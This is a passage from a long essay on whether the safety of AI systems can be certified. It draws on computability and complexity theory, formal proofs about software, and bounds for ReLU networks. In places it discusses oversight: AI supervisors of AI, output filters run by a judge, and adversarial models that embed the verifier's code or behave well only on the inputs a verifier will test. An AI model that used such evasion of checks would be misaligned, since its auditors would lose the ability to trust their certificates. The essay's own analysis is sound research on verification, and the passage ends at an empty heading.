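Even a verifier that can't open the file can do better than the example suggests by testing x = 0.05, the known limit. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the model is aligned. If the output is 0, then θ is at least 0.05, and the only aligned model that the verifier wrongly rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a much larger gap by choosing the limit after the verifier has chosen its tests. In that derivation, n tests leave an interval of aligned models unrecognised, of width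 at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

Even for real networks, which don't keep the answer in one readable parameter, proving the statistical barrier for verifiers that read weights would also prove P ≠ NP. One example is the property that a ReLU network's output never exceeds some limit on a box of inputs. This property meets Agarwal's conditions, because two networks can agree on any finite set of test inputs while one of them has a narrow spike between those inputs. But if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could read the weights and decide the property correctly for every ReLU network, although the box contains infinitely many inputs. An auditor with white-box access therefore faces only the computational barrier. For an auditor who can only send inputs and look at outputs, the statistical argument is broadly right.

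Agarwal also reports an experiment on a trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. Its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A verifier that tracks a range of possible values for each unit confirmed this on boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal interprets this shortfall as the gap predicted by the statistical barrier. But the verifier works from the weights and doesn't test the network on sample inputs, so the barrier's proof doesn't apply to it. The experiment instead measures how loose the verifier's ranges are, since 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and a laptop could check each exactly. The property may also be false, since the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of points. In that case, no sound verifier could have confirmed it on the whole region.

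### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that whatever makes a system general also makes it impossible to certify, and that every attempt to avoid this problem meets the same obstacle. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite its own program.

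One objection is that real computers have finite memory, so somebody could in principle check every state. Gumbau Mezquita answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. For any computer program, one can write a logical formula that describes a complete record of a halting run. Some finite structure satisfies the formula exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could tell whether any given formula holds in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

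Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking one fixed finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, but adds that the search may be infeasible. The example given is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to go through. However, the hardness theorem behind this example is about N × N boards for every N, and it doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Checkers on an N × N board is also provably hard, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play on the ordinary board ends in a draw. The proof took them 18 years and required examining only a small fraction of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

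The more original part of the argument concerns self-modifying systems in which a fixed rule turns each version into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some milder conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the next version instead of the current one. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

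That conclusion doesn't follow, because it leaves out the words "for every program". A small example shows this. Let "safe" mean that a program finishes on every input, a property Gumbau Mezquita also uses. Let each successor begin by running the old version on the input 0. If the result is 0, the successor finishes on the input 0 and runs forever on all others. For any other result, the successor prints that number plus one, whatever its own input. This rule turns the safe program "always print 0" into an unsafe one, so the theorem applies to the rule. If the system instead starts from "always print 1", the successors print 2, 3, 4 and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a two-line induction proves that every version is safe.

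The example works because we know the rule. Nobody has a comparable description of how a company's next training run will change a model, so in practice a certificate for today's weights doesn't cover next month's.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects having one AI supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the AGI would see only part of its behaviour, and one strong enough to see all of it would be an AGI that needed its own supervisor. The claim about weaker supervisors assumes that a verifier's verdict depends only on the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, the same assumption that undermines the statistical barrier. But the table of four cases for the two-unit network answers a question about infinitely many inputs, and checking it takes far less ability than most networks have.

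### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The clearest statement of the opposite view came in reply to *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. They used the usual proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of the forbidden word, to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do harm. They added that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of all programs.

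Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build a machine so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. The researchers added that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but this doesn't normally lead us to call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to compute.

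CSER is right on the logic, but its example, Pythagoras's theorem, is an easy one with a proof that fits on a page. Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder case. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model took 11 days to produce a version that a computer can fully check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The lack of a general procedure did not prevent a proof of this particular statement, but the proof took 358 years to arrive. CSER's response concedes the practical difficulty that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees, which it calls "a great potential source of risk".

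### Does screening bring back the class?

A common rejoinder is that AI developers do have to verify a class of models. Their research keeps producing new models, and they need a method that correctly rejects the unsafe ones, whatever training produces. On this view, it is of no practical use that Rice's theorem concerns classes of programs rather than single programs. Another form of the argument concerns a class of situations instead of a class of models. Even a single agent has to behave well in every situation it might meet, and an open-ended list of situations includes the worst cases.

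This argument is better than the one in either formal paper because it describes what developers have to do, but it doesn't show that the theorems apply. The models that a training process produces are a small part of the class of all programs, and verification may be easy for that part even if it is hard for the whole class. Developers also don't need a verdict on every model. They can release only the models that a sound verifier confirms, and retrain or discard those for which it returns "don't know". Such a verifier is incomplete, and the hardness theorems don't rule out incomplete verifiers.

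The rejoinder does succeed against a lazier version of the escape view. If somebody finds a clever proof for one model, the developer still has no screening procedure, because the next model may need a different proof. And a sound verifier is useful only if some models worth having pass it, which no theorem promises. (Screening also has a statistical cost when the test is imperfect, since every new candidate is another chance for a bad model to pass.)

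The argument about open-ended situations conflates two problems. The first is whether the model satisfies a property on a specified region of inputs, which has a definite answer however large the region is. The second is whether that region includes every input the model will receive after release. This depends on the world, so no proof about the weights can establish it.

### Systems built from proved parts

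Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary models and conclude that developers should stop producing them. In their informal proof of undecidability, a model contains the verifier's own code, runs it on itself and then acts so that the verdict is false. To avoid this, Melo and colleagues would start with a finite set of components and a finite set of ways to combine them. They would prove that each component has the desired property and that each way of combining components preserves it. Every system built this way then has the property, so developers can certify infinitely many systems without inspecting each one.

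Whether a property survives combination can depend on how the networks are combined. If two networks have outputs that never exceed 1, their average never exceeds 1 either, but their sum may. Finishing in a limited time survives combination well, because each layer of a network takes a fixed number of steps and so does any finite stack of layers. But a language model that runs in a loop as an agent may not finish. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. The counter would make the system's other properties decidable, though they note that deciding them may still be intractable.

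Their most practical proposal is a filter. A program they call a judge checks each input and output, and if it rejects them, the system sends a stock answer that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge whatever the network inside it does. For example, one of the 32-unit networks that Soltanalian built from logical formulas has a largest output of 8/3, so it violates the property "the output never exceeds 2.5". Adding one more ReLU can make the final output 2.5 − ReLU(2.5 − y), where y is the old output. This is the smaller of y and 2.5, so the property now holds. It would hold for any other network with the same ending, so proving it doesn't require solving a formula. We still don't know the inner network's largest output in general, but we often don't need to.

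A filter can only enforce what the judge can compute. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and for a language model it clearly would be. One ReLU is enough to check that an output is at most 2.5, but nobody knows how to write a program that always correctly judges whether an answer "gives no useful help to a poisoner". A judge that sees one output at a time can also approve a series of steps that are harmful only in combination.

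Gumbau Mezquita objects that considering only finite machines that halt doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee would have to cover every configuration that self-modification might produce. This objection is serious if the system can rewrite its own filter. But if the filter runs on hardware that the system can't alter, the guarantee also covers later versions of the network.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

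Ordinary software is the best evidence for the escape view. Proving things about it used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 of the project's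 test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input under 64 MB, assuming a particular mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. In *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the Russian technology site OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

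Whether an arbitrary program ever makes a memory error is undecidable, by the same argument that applies to printing a forbidden word. Neither this nor the number of inputs prevented these proofs. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different files under 64 MB, compared with about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs for a language model that reads a million tokens. Agarwal argues that a limited number of trials can't support a claim about so many inputs. This is true of Google's tests but doesn't apply to the proofs, which follow the structure of the code.

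The result also counts against the pessimists' claim that provable software has to be designed for proof from the start. These libraries already existed, and Claude worked from their compiled machine code.

People wrote those programs, however, and wrote them so that other people could understand them. A programmer who writes a loop over a list usually has a reason to believe that the loop never runs past the end. That reason survives in the structure of the compiled program, where a prover can recover it. This is even more true of seL4, because its developers had verification in mind. Training adjusts weights until the outputs score well, and nobody needs a reason to believe that a given weight is safe. The weights may have structure that a proof could use, but researchers would have to find out whether it exists, and success with software is weak evidence that it does.

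When a bug blocked a proof, Claude could also change a few lines and prove the corrected program, whereas an auditor has to judge the file as it is. A developer could change the weights, but can rarely remove one bad behaviour without changing anything else.

It was also unusually easy to say what Claude should prove, since "does not crash" means much the same thing for every library. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that the bottleneck has moved to writing those as proofs become easier to produce. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but observes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The same technique could plausibly prove that the software running a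 language model never crashes, whatever the weights are. That would be a theorem about a particular AI system, but we would learn nothing from it about what the model writes.

The proofs for these libraries show that a particular proof can exist even when no general procedure does. They don't show whether anyone can find a proof about the behaviour of a large trained network, which may take far too much work even if no theorem forbids it.

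### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side holds fixed. Gumbau Mezquita says that one can check a general system at a single instant, which is most of what CSER wanted to establish, but denies that anyone can extend the check to whatever the system becomes next. Agarwal fixes the property and lets the model vary, whereas Melo and colleagues fix the rules of construction. CSER describes an auditor who has a fixed file and a fixed list of properties on the day of the audit. If the company later replaces the file, the auditor needs either a new proof or an argument that covers the change.

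The two sides don't really dispute that a safe feedforward ReLU network has a proof of safety, since a complete check of its activation patterns would be one. But the auditor needs a short certificate, and if NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have none in any given proof system. Neither side shows whether the networks that companies train are among them. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a particular deployed system ever falls into the gap is an empirical question.

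It also matters who made the model. Melo and colleagues' adversary contains the verifier's code, and Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that behave correctly on exactly the inputs the verifier will check and badly on all others. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce anything like these. An auditor who suspects the developer of bad faith has more reason to worry about them, though a model finished before the auditor chose a verifier can't have been built around that choice unless the developer guessed it.

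Finally, the auditor doesn't have to find the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, remarks that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when asked for a proof, because the proof checker, a small program that people have verified separately, will reject it. An auditor can therefore accept a proof from a source it doesn't trust, including the developer, as long as the auditor controls the checker and the statement to be proved. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement, proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts. The objection is that the AI then couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Similarly, requiring a proof before a model's release would keep some safe models from being released. That burden falls on the developer, who, unlike the auditor, can train a different model that is easier to prove safe.

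## One verifier for all models, one for each size, or one for each model

The two sides hold different things fixed, and much of the difference comes from the order of "for every" and "there is". Every model may have a verifier even if no single verifier works for every model, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. Complexity theory also studies an intermediate case, with a separate verifier for each input size.

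An instance of the verification problem consists of one network and one property, and its size n is the length of the file that describes both. In the table, x stands for an instance, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Arrangement | Statement | In symbols | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier for all | There is an efficient program that is right about every instance | ∃V ∀x | Not if P ≠ NP |
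| One for each size | For every n there is a small circuit that is right about every instance of size n | ∀n ∃Vₙ ∀x of size n | Not unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| One for each instance | For every instance there is a fast program that is right about it | ∀x ∃Vₓ | Always |

Agarwal's trilemma is about using one verifier for all models. CSER's reply is closer to using one for each model, although CSER wanted a proof, which is a stronger requirement than a correct answer.

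### One small circuit for each size

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton described the hope behind the middle row in 1982. They wrote that even if P differs from NP, for every length ℓ there might be a very short program that handles all formulas of that length in ℓ² steps. In their draft textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to find a small circuit that solves 3-SAT with up to 100,000 variables and put it on a chip. Regulators could try the same for neural networks. The search might take years, but it would have to succeed only once for each size, and every later audit would be quick.

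The circuit has to be small, as in the definition of P/poly, because one of unlimited size could simply store every answer.

A theorem that Karp and Lipton published in 1980, and that Michael Sipser improved, makes such circuits look unlikely. It concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts classes of problems into levels by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their questions. NP and coNP, with one phrase each, form the first level. The second level consists of Σ₂ᴾ, whose questions have the form "there is … such that for all …", and Π₂ᴾ, whose questions have the form "for all … there is …". The theorem states that if NP is contained in P/poly, the hierarchy collapses, and every higher level equals Σ₂ᴾ. Most theorists expect instead that each level contains problems that the level below lacks.

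The designer's problem that Marro and Lombardi studied illustrates the proof. The designer hopes that some choice of weights makes a given layout robust at a given input. The opposite claim is that for every choice of weights there is a nearby input that changes the label. This claim has the form "for all … there is …", and deciding whether it is true is among the hardest problems in Π₂ᴾ. Now suppose that for each size, one small circuit could verify all networks of that size.

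Such circuits could also be chained together to find bad inputs, as Trevisan (2010) explains in the lecture notes *CS254*. The first circuit checks whether any bad input has 1 as its first bit. If one does, it fixes that bit at 1, and otherwise at 0. The next circuit does the same for the second bit, with the first bit fixed, and so on. An input of m bits requires m checks, so the combined circuit is somewhat larger but still of polynomial size. It takes a network's weights and outputs a bad input whenever one exists.

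The pessimist can now restate the claim as the statement that there is a small circuit C such that, for every choice of weights, C prints a nearby input that changes the label. If the original claim is true, the chained circuit is such a C. If the original claim is false, some choice of weights is robust, and no circuit can print such an input for it. The two claims are therefore equivalent, but the new one has the form "there is … such that for all …". This means a Π₂ᴾ-complete problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, and the same swap removes every further alternation of quantifiers.

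This is evidence that the circuits don't exist, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody has ruled out a collapse. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) lists later work that strengthens the case a little by showing that the collapse would go further, to a class inside Σ₂ᴾ. Direct evidence about circuit size was very weak when Arora and Barak wrote. After two decades of effort, the best lower bound for any problem in NP was 5n gates, which is far too low to rule out small circuits.

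In November 2026 Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI proved a comparable statement in algebra, written VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which is the sum of all products of n entries, with one entry from each row and one from each column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, and it is easy to compute. The proofs show that no family of polynomial-size circuits built from addition and multiplication computes the permanent, even if the circuits for different n are unrelated.

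Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why the result doesn't settle the matter for ordinary circuits, which work on bits and may be much more powerful. A quick randomised test can tell whether an arithmetic circuit's output is always zero, but the corresponding question about a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates is NP-complete. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered it from 97%.

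A verifier could also use both a certificate for each safe network and some advice for each size. Buhrman, Chang and Fortnow (2002) proved in *One Bit of Advice* that a single bit of advice per size would give every true coNP statement a short, checkable certificate exactly when the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a class called Dᴾ, which is even lower than Σ₂ᴾ. Problems in Dᴾ combine one NP question with one coNP question, such as "does this network violate its property while that one satisfies its own?" The paper also proves a similar equivalence for any fixed number of advice bits.

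So unless the hierarchy collapses, a verifier designed for one size of network faces much the same obstacle as a verifier for all sizes.

### A program that prints the answer

If each model can have its own verifier, a correct and fast one always exists. A property either holds or fails, so either the program that prints "holds" or the program that prints "fails" is right. For ten properties, 1,024 programs cover every possible list of answers. One of them is right about all ten, and it is fast however large the model is, because it only prints a fixed list. No theorem can rule out this program, but an auditor still has to work out which of the 1,024 it is.

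Mathematics has many examples of this. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and it stayed open until the proof that Computational Complexity mentions in its December 2026 post. A program that printed "true" would have given the right answer in 1859. The proof gave people a reason to believe that answer, though it didn't make the program faster or more accurate.

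The number of questions a program must answer also matters, as chess on the ordinary 8 × 8 board shows. With perfect play, the opening position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so one of three very short programs prints the right result. A program that gives the right result for every position also exists, since a table can list every position with its result, but nobody could store a table that long. Both programs still count as constant-time algorithms in complexity theory, because the board's size is fixed.

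These two chess programs correspond to two things an auditor might want. To check a single property of a single model, a one-line program is enough, as it is for the opening position. A tool for answering any question about that model needs to be more like the table, even though the model is still fixed.

### Hash functions and human ignorance

Cryptographers met the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string of bits. A good hash function should be collision-resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find two files with the same hash. SHA-1, for example, always produces 160 bits. There are 2¹⁶¹ − 1 strings of up to 160 bits but only 2¹⁶⁰ possible hashes, so at least two of these strings must have the same hash. A short program that prints such a pair must also exist, even if nobody knows which two strings it should contain.

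The claim "no efficient program finds a collision in SHA-1" has been false since SHA-1 appeared, because a short program that prints a collision exists even if nobody knows how to write it. Rogaway (2007) concludes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that collision resistance depends on what people know. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. After that, anyone could write the program, although SHA-1 itself had not changed.

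The usual workaround replaces the single function with a large family of functions, each with its own key. Someone then draws a key at random, and a program has to find a collision for that key. A short program can't store collisions for every key, so the definition makes sense again. Rogaway objects that nobody chose SHA-1 this way. The US standards agency NIST published one function and never said it had drawn it at random from a family. The definition also no longer captures the simple goal of a fixed function in which people can't find collisions.

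Moving from one network to a class of networks has the same advantage and the same cost. It makes hardness easy to define, but the resulting theorem is no longer about the auditor's model. (A distribution is at least less artificial for networks than for SHA-1, since training really does start from random numbers.)

Rogaway keeps the hash function fixed and changes the form of the theorem. Digital signature schemes commonly sign a file's hash instead of the whole file. A traditional security theorem states that if an effective attack on the signatures exists, so does an effective program that finds collisions. For a fixed hash function that theorem is worthless, because the collision program exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway gives an explicit recipe that turns any attack somebody has into a collision or into a forgery against the underlying signature scheme. The attack therefore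 remains unknown as long as nobody knows how to produce either one.

We can make a statement of this kind about one network. We multiply two random thousand-digit primes to get a number M, write a 3-SAT formula stating that two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product M, and turn the formula into a network by Soltanalian's method. The property to verify is that the network's output stays below the level that a satisfying assignment would reach. Everyone who knows how M was made knows that this property fails. But any method of finding a counterexample would also factor M, because we can round the input's coordinates to 0 or 1, as in Soltanalian's proof, and read off the factors. We can also hide whether the property holds by adding a condition to the formula, such as "the second digit of the smaller factor is even".

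That argument is about a single network rather than all networks, and it depends on someone having built that network around a factoring problem. Ordinary training doesn't tie a model to such a problem, and without that link it is hard to say in what sense a particular trained model is hard to verify.

### The length of a special-purpose verifier

Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, found a way to talk about the difficulty of one instance without allowing the trivial programs to spoil the definition. Their programs may answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Given a problem and a time limit t, which is usually a polynomial in the input's length, the instance complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that

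- finishes within the time limit on every input,
- never gives a wrong "yes" or "no" on any input, and
- answers "yes" or "no" on x.

For our problem, this is the length of the shortest fast verifier that gives a definite answer about the network in question and is never wrong about any network. It must be sound and never wrongly return "fails", but it can return "don't know" about every other network.

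A program that prints "holds" for every input no longer qualifies, since it is wrong about every network that violates its property. However, another trivial program does qualify. It compares its input with a stored copy of x, prints the right answer if they match, and returns "don't know" otherwise. The definition can't exclude this program, but it counts the stored copy as part of the program's length. Instance complexity is therefore never much greater than the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest fast program that prints x. For a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, the stored copy might take two terabytes.

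The interesting instances are mostly those for which a much shorter program will do. For example, one short program can recognise networks that Soltanalian's method built from formulas with at most 20 variables, try every corner of the box (about a million at most), and return "don't know" for everything else. Each of these networks then has an instance complexity no greater than the length of that program. Similarly, if a practical verifier that computes bounds is sound and fast, and its "fails" answers are correct, the length of its code is an upper limit on the instance complexity of every model it can settle.

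Ko and colleagues proved that a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit and constant c, every instance has instance complexity at most c. If the problem is in P, an efficient algorithm for the whole problem is also a special-purpose program for each instance, and its length is the same for every instance. Conversely, if every instance has a suitable program of at most c bits, there are fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ programs to consider. An algorithm can take the ones that are always fast and never wrong, and run all of them on the given instance. At least one answers, and any that answer are right. Since the number of programs is constant, this algorithm is efficient.

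(The proof doesn't explain how to pick out the programs that are never wrong. It only shows that the right selection exists, so human ignorance comes back even in a theorem about P.)

Reachability is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, its instance complexity is unbounded. For any polynomial time limit and any length c, some network and property need a special-purpose verifier longer than c to meet the time limit.

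A stronger theorem covers programs whose length may grow slowly with the size of the instance. If P ≠ NP, then for every constant c, infinitely many instances of any NP-hard problem need programs longer than c log n. For logical formulas, the proof resembles the branch-and-bound method that real verifiers use.

Suppose every formula had a suitable program of at most c log n bits. There are fewer than 2nᶜ programs of that length (about two trillion if n is a million and c is 2), so an algorithm could run them all, though without identifying which ones make mistakes. If all those that answer agree, the answer is right, because at least one of them never errs. If they disagree, the algorithm sets one variable to true and then to false, and decides the two smaller formulas in the same way. The original formula has a solution exactly when one of the smaller ones does, so this gives the right answer,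 and the algorithm can delete every program that got it wrong. Each resolved disagreement removes at least one program, so there can be only polynomially many disagreements. The algorithm is therefore efficient, and P = NP.

The same counting connects help for one instance with help for one size. If every instance of size n has a suitable program of at most c log n bits, there are few enough such programs to combine all the reliable ones into a single polynomial-size circuit that handles every instance of size n. The argument fails for longer programs. There are about 2 to the power √n programs of √n bits, too many to put into a small circuit, so every network could have a fairly short verifier of its own without any small circuit covering them all.

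Ko and colleagues conjectured that every problem without an efficient algorithm has infinitely many instances for which no special-purpose program is much shorter than one that stores the instance. They proved a version of this for NP-hard problems, assuming that some problems whose solutions take exponential time to check can't be solved in exponential time. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved a strong version for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, with no unproved assumption. Their idea is that a random string has no distinguishing features, so a fast program that never errs can hardly recognise it as random except by storing it.

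The version for NP-hard problems is less of an obstacle for an auditor than it sounds. The instances found in the proof are highly regular, and a program of length proportional to log n can print them. No method does better than storing such an instance, but storing it takes little space.

The conjecture also fails once there is no time limit. In *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, Kummer constructed an undecidable problem in which every instance has a special-purpose program not much longer than the logarithm of the length of the instance's shortest description. No algorithm solves the whole problem, yet every instance has a program far shorter than a stored copy. The example is artificial and doesn't concern neural networks, but it shows that we can't infer the difficulty of individual instances from the difficulty of the class.

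Instance complexity has two drawbacks as a measure of one audit. First, changing the programming language can change its value by up to a constant. This doesn't affect how it grows over infinitely many instances, but the value for one model could be large in one language and tiny in another that has the answer built in. The second, more serious drawback is that the definition requires only that the program never errs, not that anyone can show this. If a two-terabyte model satisfies its property, the program that stores a copy of the model and the answer "holds" qualifies, and it fits on an ordinary disk. But the auditor would have to verify the model to know that this program is sound.

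A certificate with a general program for checking it is also a special-purpose verifier, but the auditor has a reason to trust this one. Someone can prove once that the checker is sound, before seeing any particular model, and that proof covers every certificate it checks. The certificate and checker together may well be longer than the program with the stored copy.

### One network and every question about it

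So far the property has been part of the instance. Suppose now that the auditor fixes only the network and wants a verifier specialised to it that can answer any question about its behaviour. The verifier may take years to build and may use everything anyone has learned about these weights. One might hope that studying a single network for long enough makes every question about it easy.

Building a separate verifier for each model doesn't make verification efficient in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This conclusion comes from combining Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network with the Karp–Lipton theorem, and neither pair of researchers states it. The derivation moves the logical formula out of the network's weights and into its inputs.

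For each number of variables v, build one network with two groups of inputs. The first group, x₁ to xᵥ, represents an assignment. The second group has a switch s for every possible clause on three different variables, and turning a switch on puts that clause into the formula. There are 8 × v(v − 1)(v − 2)/6 such clauses, because there are eight ways to negate three variables. The output is

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(sⱼ − Lⱼ),

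where Lⱼ is the sum of the three literal values in clause j. (As before, a literal's value is x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation.) The first sum takes two ReLUs per variable and the second takes one per clause, so the network has one hidden layer and its size is polynomial in v.

We encode a particular formula by setting its clauses' switches to 1 and all the others to 0, and we let each xᵢ range from 0 to 1. A clause contributes ReLU(1 − Lⱼ) if its switch is 1 and ReLU(−Lⱼ), which is zero, if its switch is 0. When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, a switched-on clause contributes 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false, and the first sum is v/2. The output at such an assignment is therefore v/2 minus the number of false clauses in the formula.

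This also holds for fractional inputs. Suppose the formula has no solution, and take any input x. Round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let dᵢ be the distance it moves. The first sum is v/2 minus the sum of the dᵢ. The rounded assignment makes some clause false, so that clause's three literals all round to 0, and Lⱼ equals D, the sum of their rounding distances. That clause alone subtracts at least 1 − D, and the rounding distances subtract at least D, so the output is at most v/2 − 1.

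If the formula does have a solution, the output reaches v/2. So the property "y never exceeds v/2 − ½" holds exactly when the formula has no solution, with a margin of ½ on either side.

With three variables, the network has 14 ReLUs and eight switches. If all eight are on, every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the largest output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the property "y never exceeds 1" holds. Turning off the switch for (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) lets the output reach 1.5 at (0, 0, 0), and the property fails. Soltanalian's method needed a different network for each of these two formulas, but here both are questions about the same network.

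Suppose that for every v, a verifier specialised to this network could answer all such questions correctly, and that it were a circuit of size polynomial in v. It would take the switch settings as its input and decide whether the formula has a solution. Polynomial-size circuits would then solve 3-SAT, so NP would be in P/poly and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This would hold however much work went into designing the circuits, because P/poly limits only their size. Fixing the weight inputs of a general verifier, which Arora and Barak call hardwiring, wouldn't help either, because it would produce another circuit specialised to the same network.

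Jehoshua Bruck and Moni Naor applied similar reasoning to error-correcting codes in 1990. They showed that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some families of codes have no small decoding circuits, even with unlimited time to study each code in advance.

Questions that fix some inputs and leave others free are fairly common. An auditor might hold the developer's instructions to a language model fixed and ask whether any user message can produce a certain kind of answer. If the model could reliably check whether an assignment satisfies a formula, some questions of this form would amount to 3-SAT. Actual language models make mistakes and accept a limited amount of text, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that people may be able to ask harder questions about more capable models.

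The derivation doesn't cover two cases. One is a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", because it isn't complete. The other is a verifier that only has to check an auditor's short list of properties, not answer every question. A short, correct program exists for that list, but the difficulty is again finding out which program it is.

It also concerns an infinite family of networks, one for each v, and proves nothing about any one of them. For the network with three variables, a complete verifier for these questions only has to return "holds" if all eight switches are on and "fails" otherwise. The network with 100 variables has 1,293,600 switches. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for it, but the theorem doesn't exclude one. In 2007 the best lower bound for any problem in NP was 5n gates, so nobody could have ruled out a complete verifier with seven million gates for that network,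 or between five and six gates for each switch.

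## Proofs obtained for networks that were actually trained

The theorems do not settle whether the networks people train have certificates short enough to find. Verifiers have produced proofs about many small trained networks, mostly by combining bound propagation with branch and bound. A network with three ReLUs can show how the two methods work and what kind of proof they produce.

### Bound propagation

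Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

The property is that y always stays below 0.6.

Bound propagation uses the limits on the inputs to compute limits on each unit in turn. A verifier that keeps only one range per unit, as in the earlier two-unit example, puts the first unit between 0 and 2 and the other two between 0 and 1, so it can't rule out y = 2.

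Better versions keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose the sum s entering a unit lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU(s) then fits inside the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which means that the unit's output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that this triangle is the tightest convex region that contains the graph.

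For the first unit, s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. The other two units enter with a minus sign, so for them we need lower limits. Each is at least 0 and at least its own input, and therefore at least half its input. Putting these together gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 − x₁/2 − x₂/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the limit on y drops from 2 to 1. Any fraction between 0 and 1 could validly replace the halves, and good verifiers tune these fractions automatically, but in this example no choice brings the limit below 1. Since 1 is still above 0.6, the verifier has to start splitting.

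### Branch and bound

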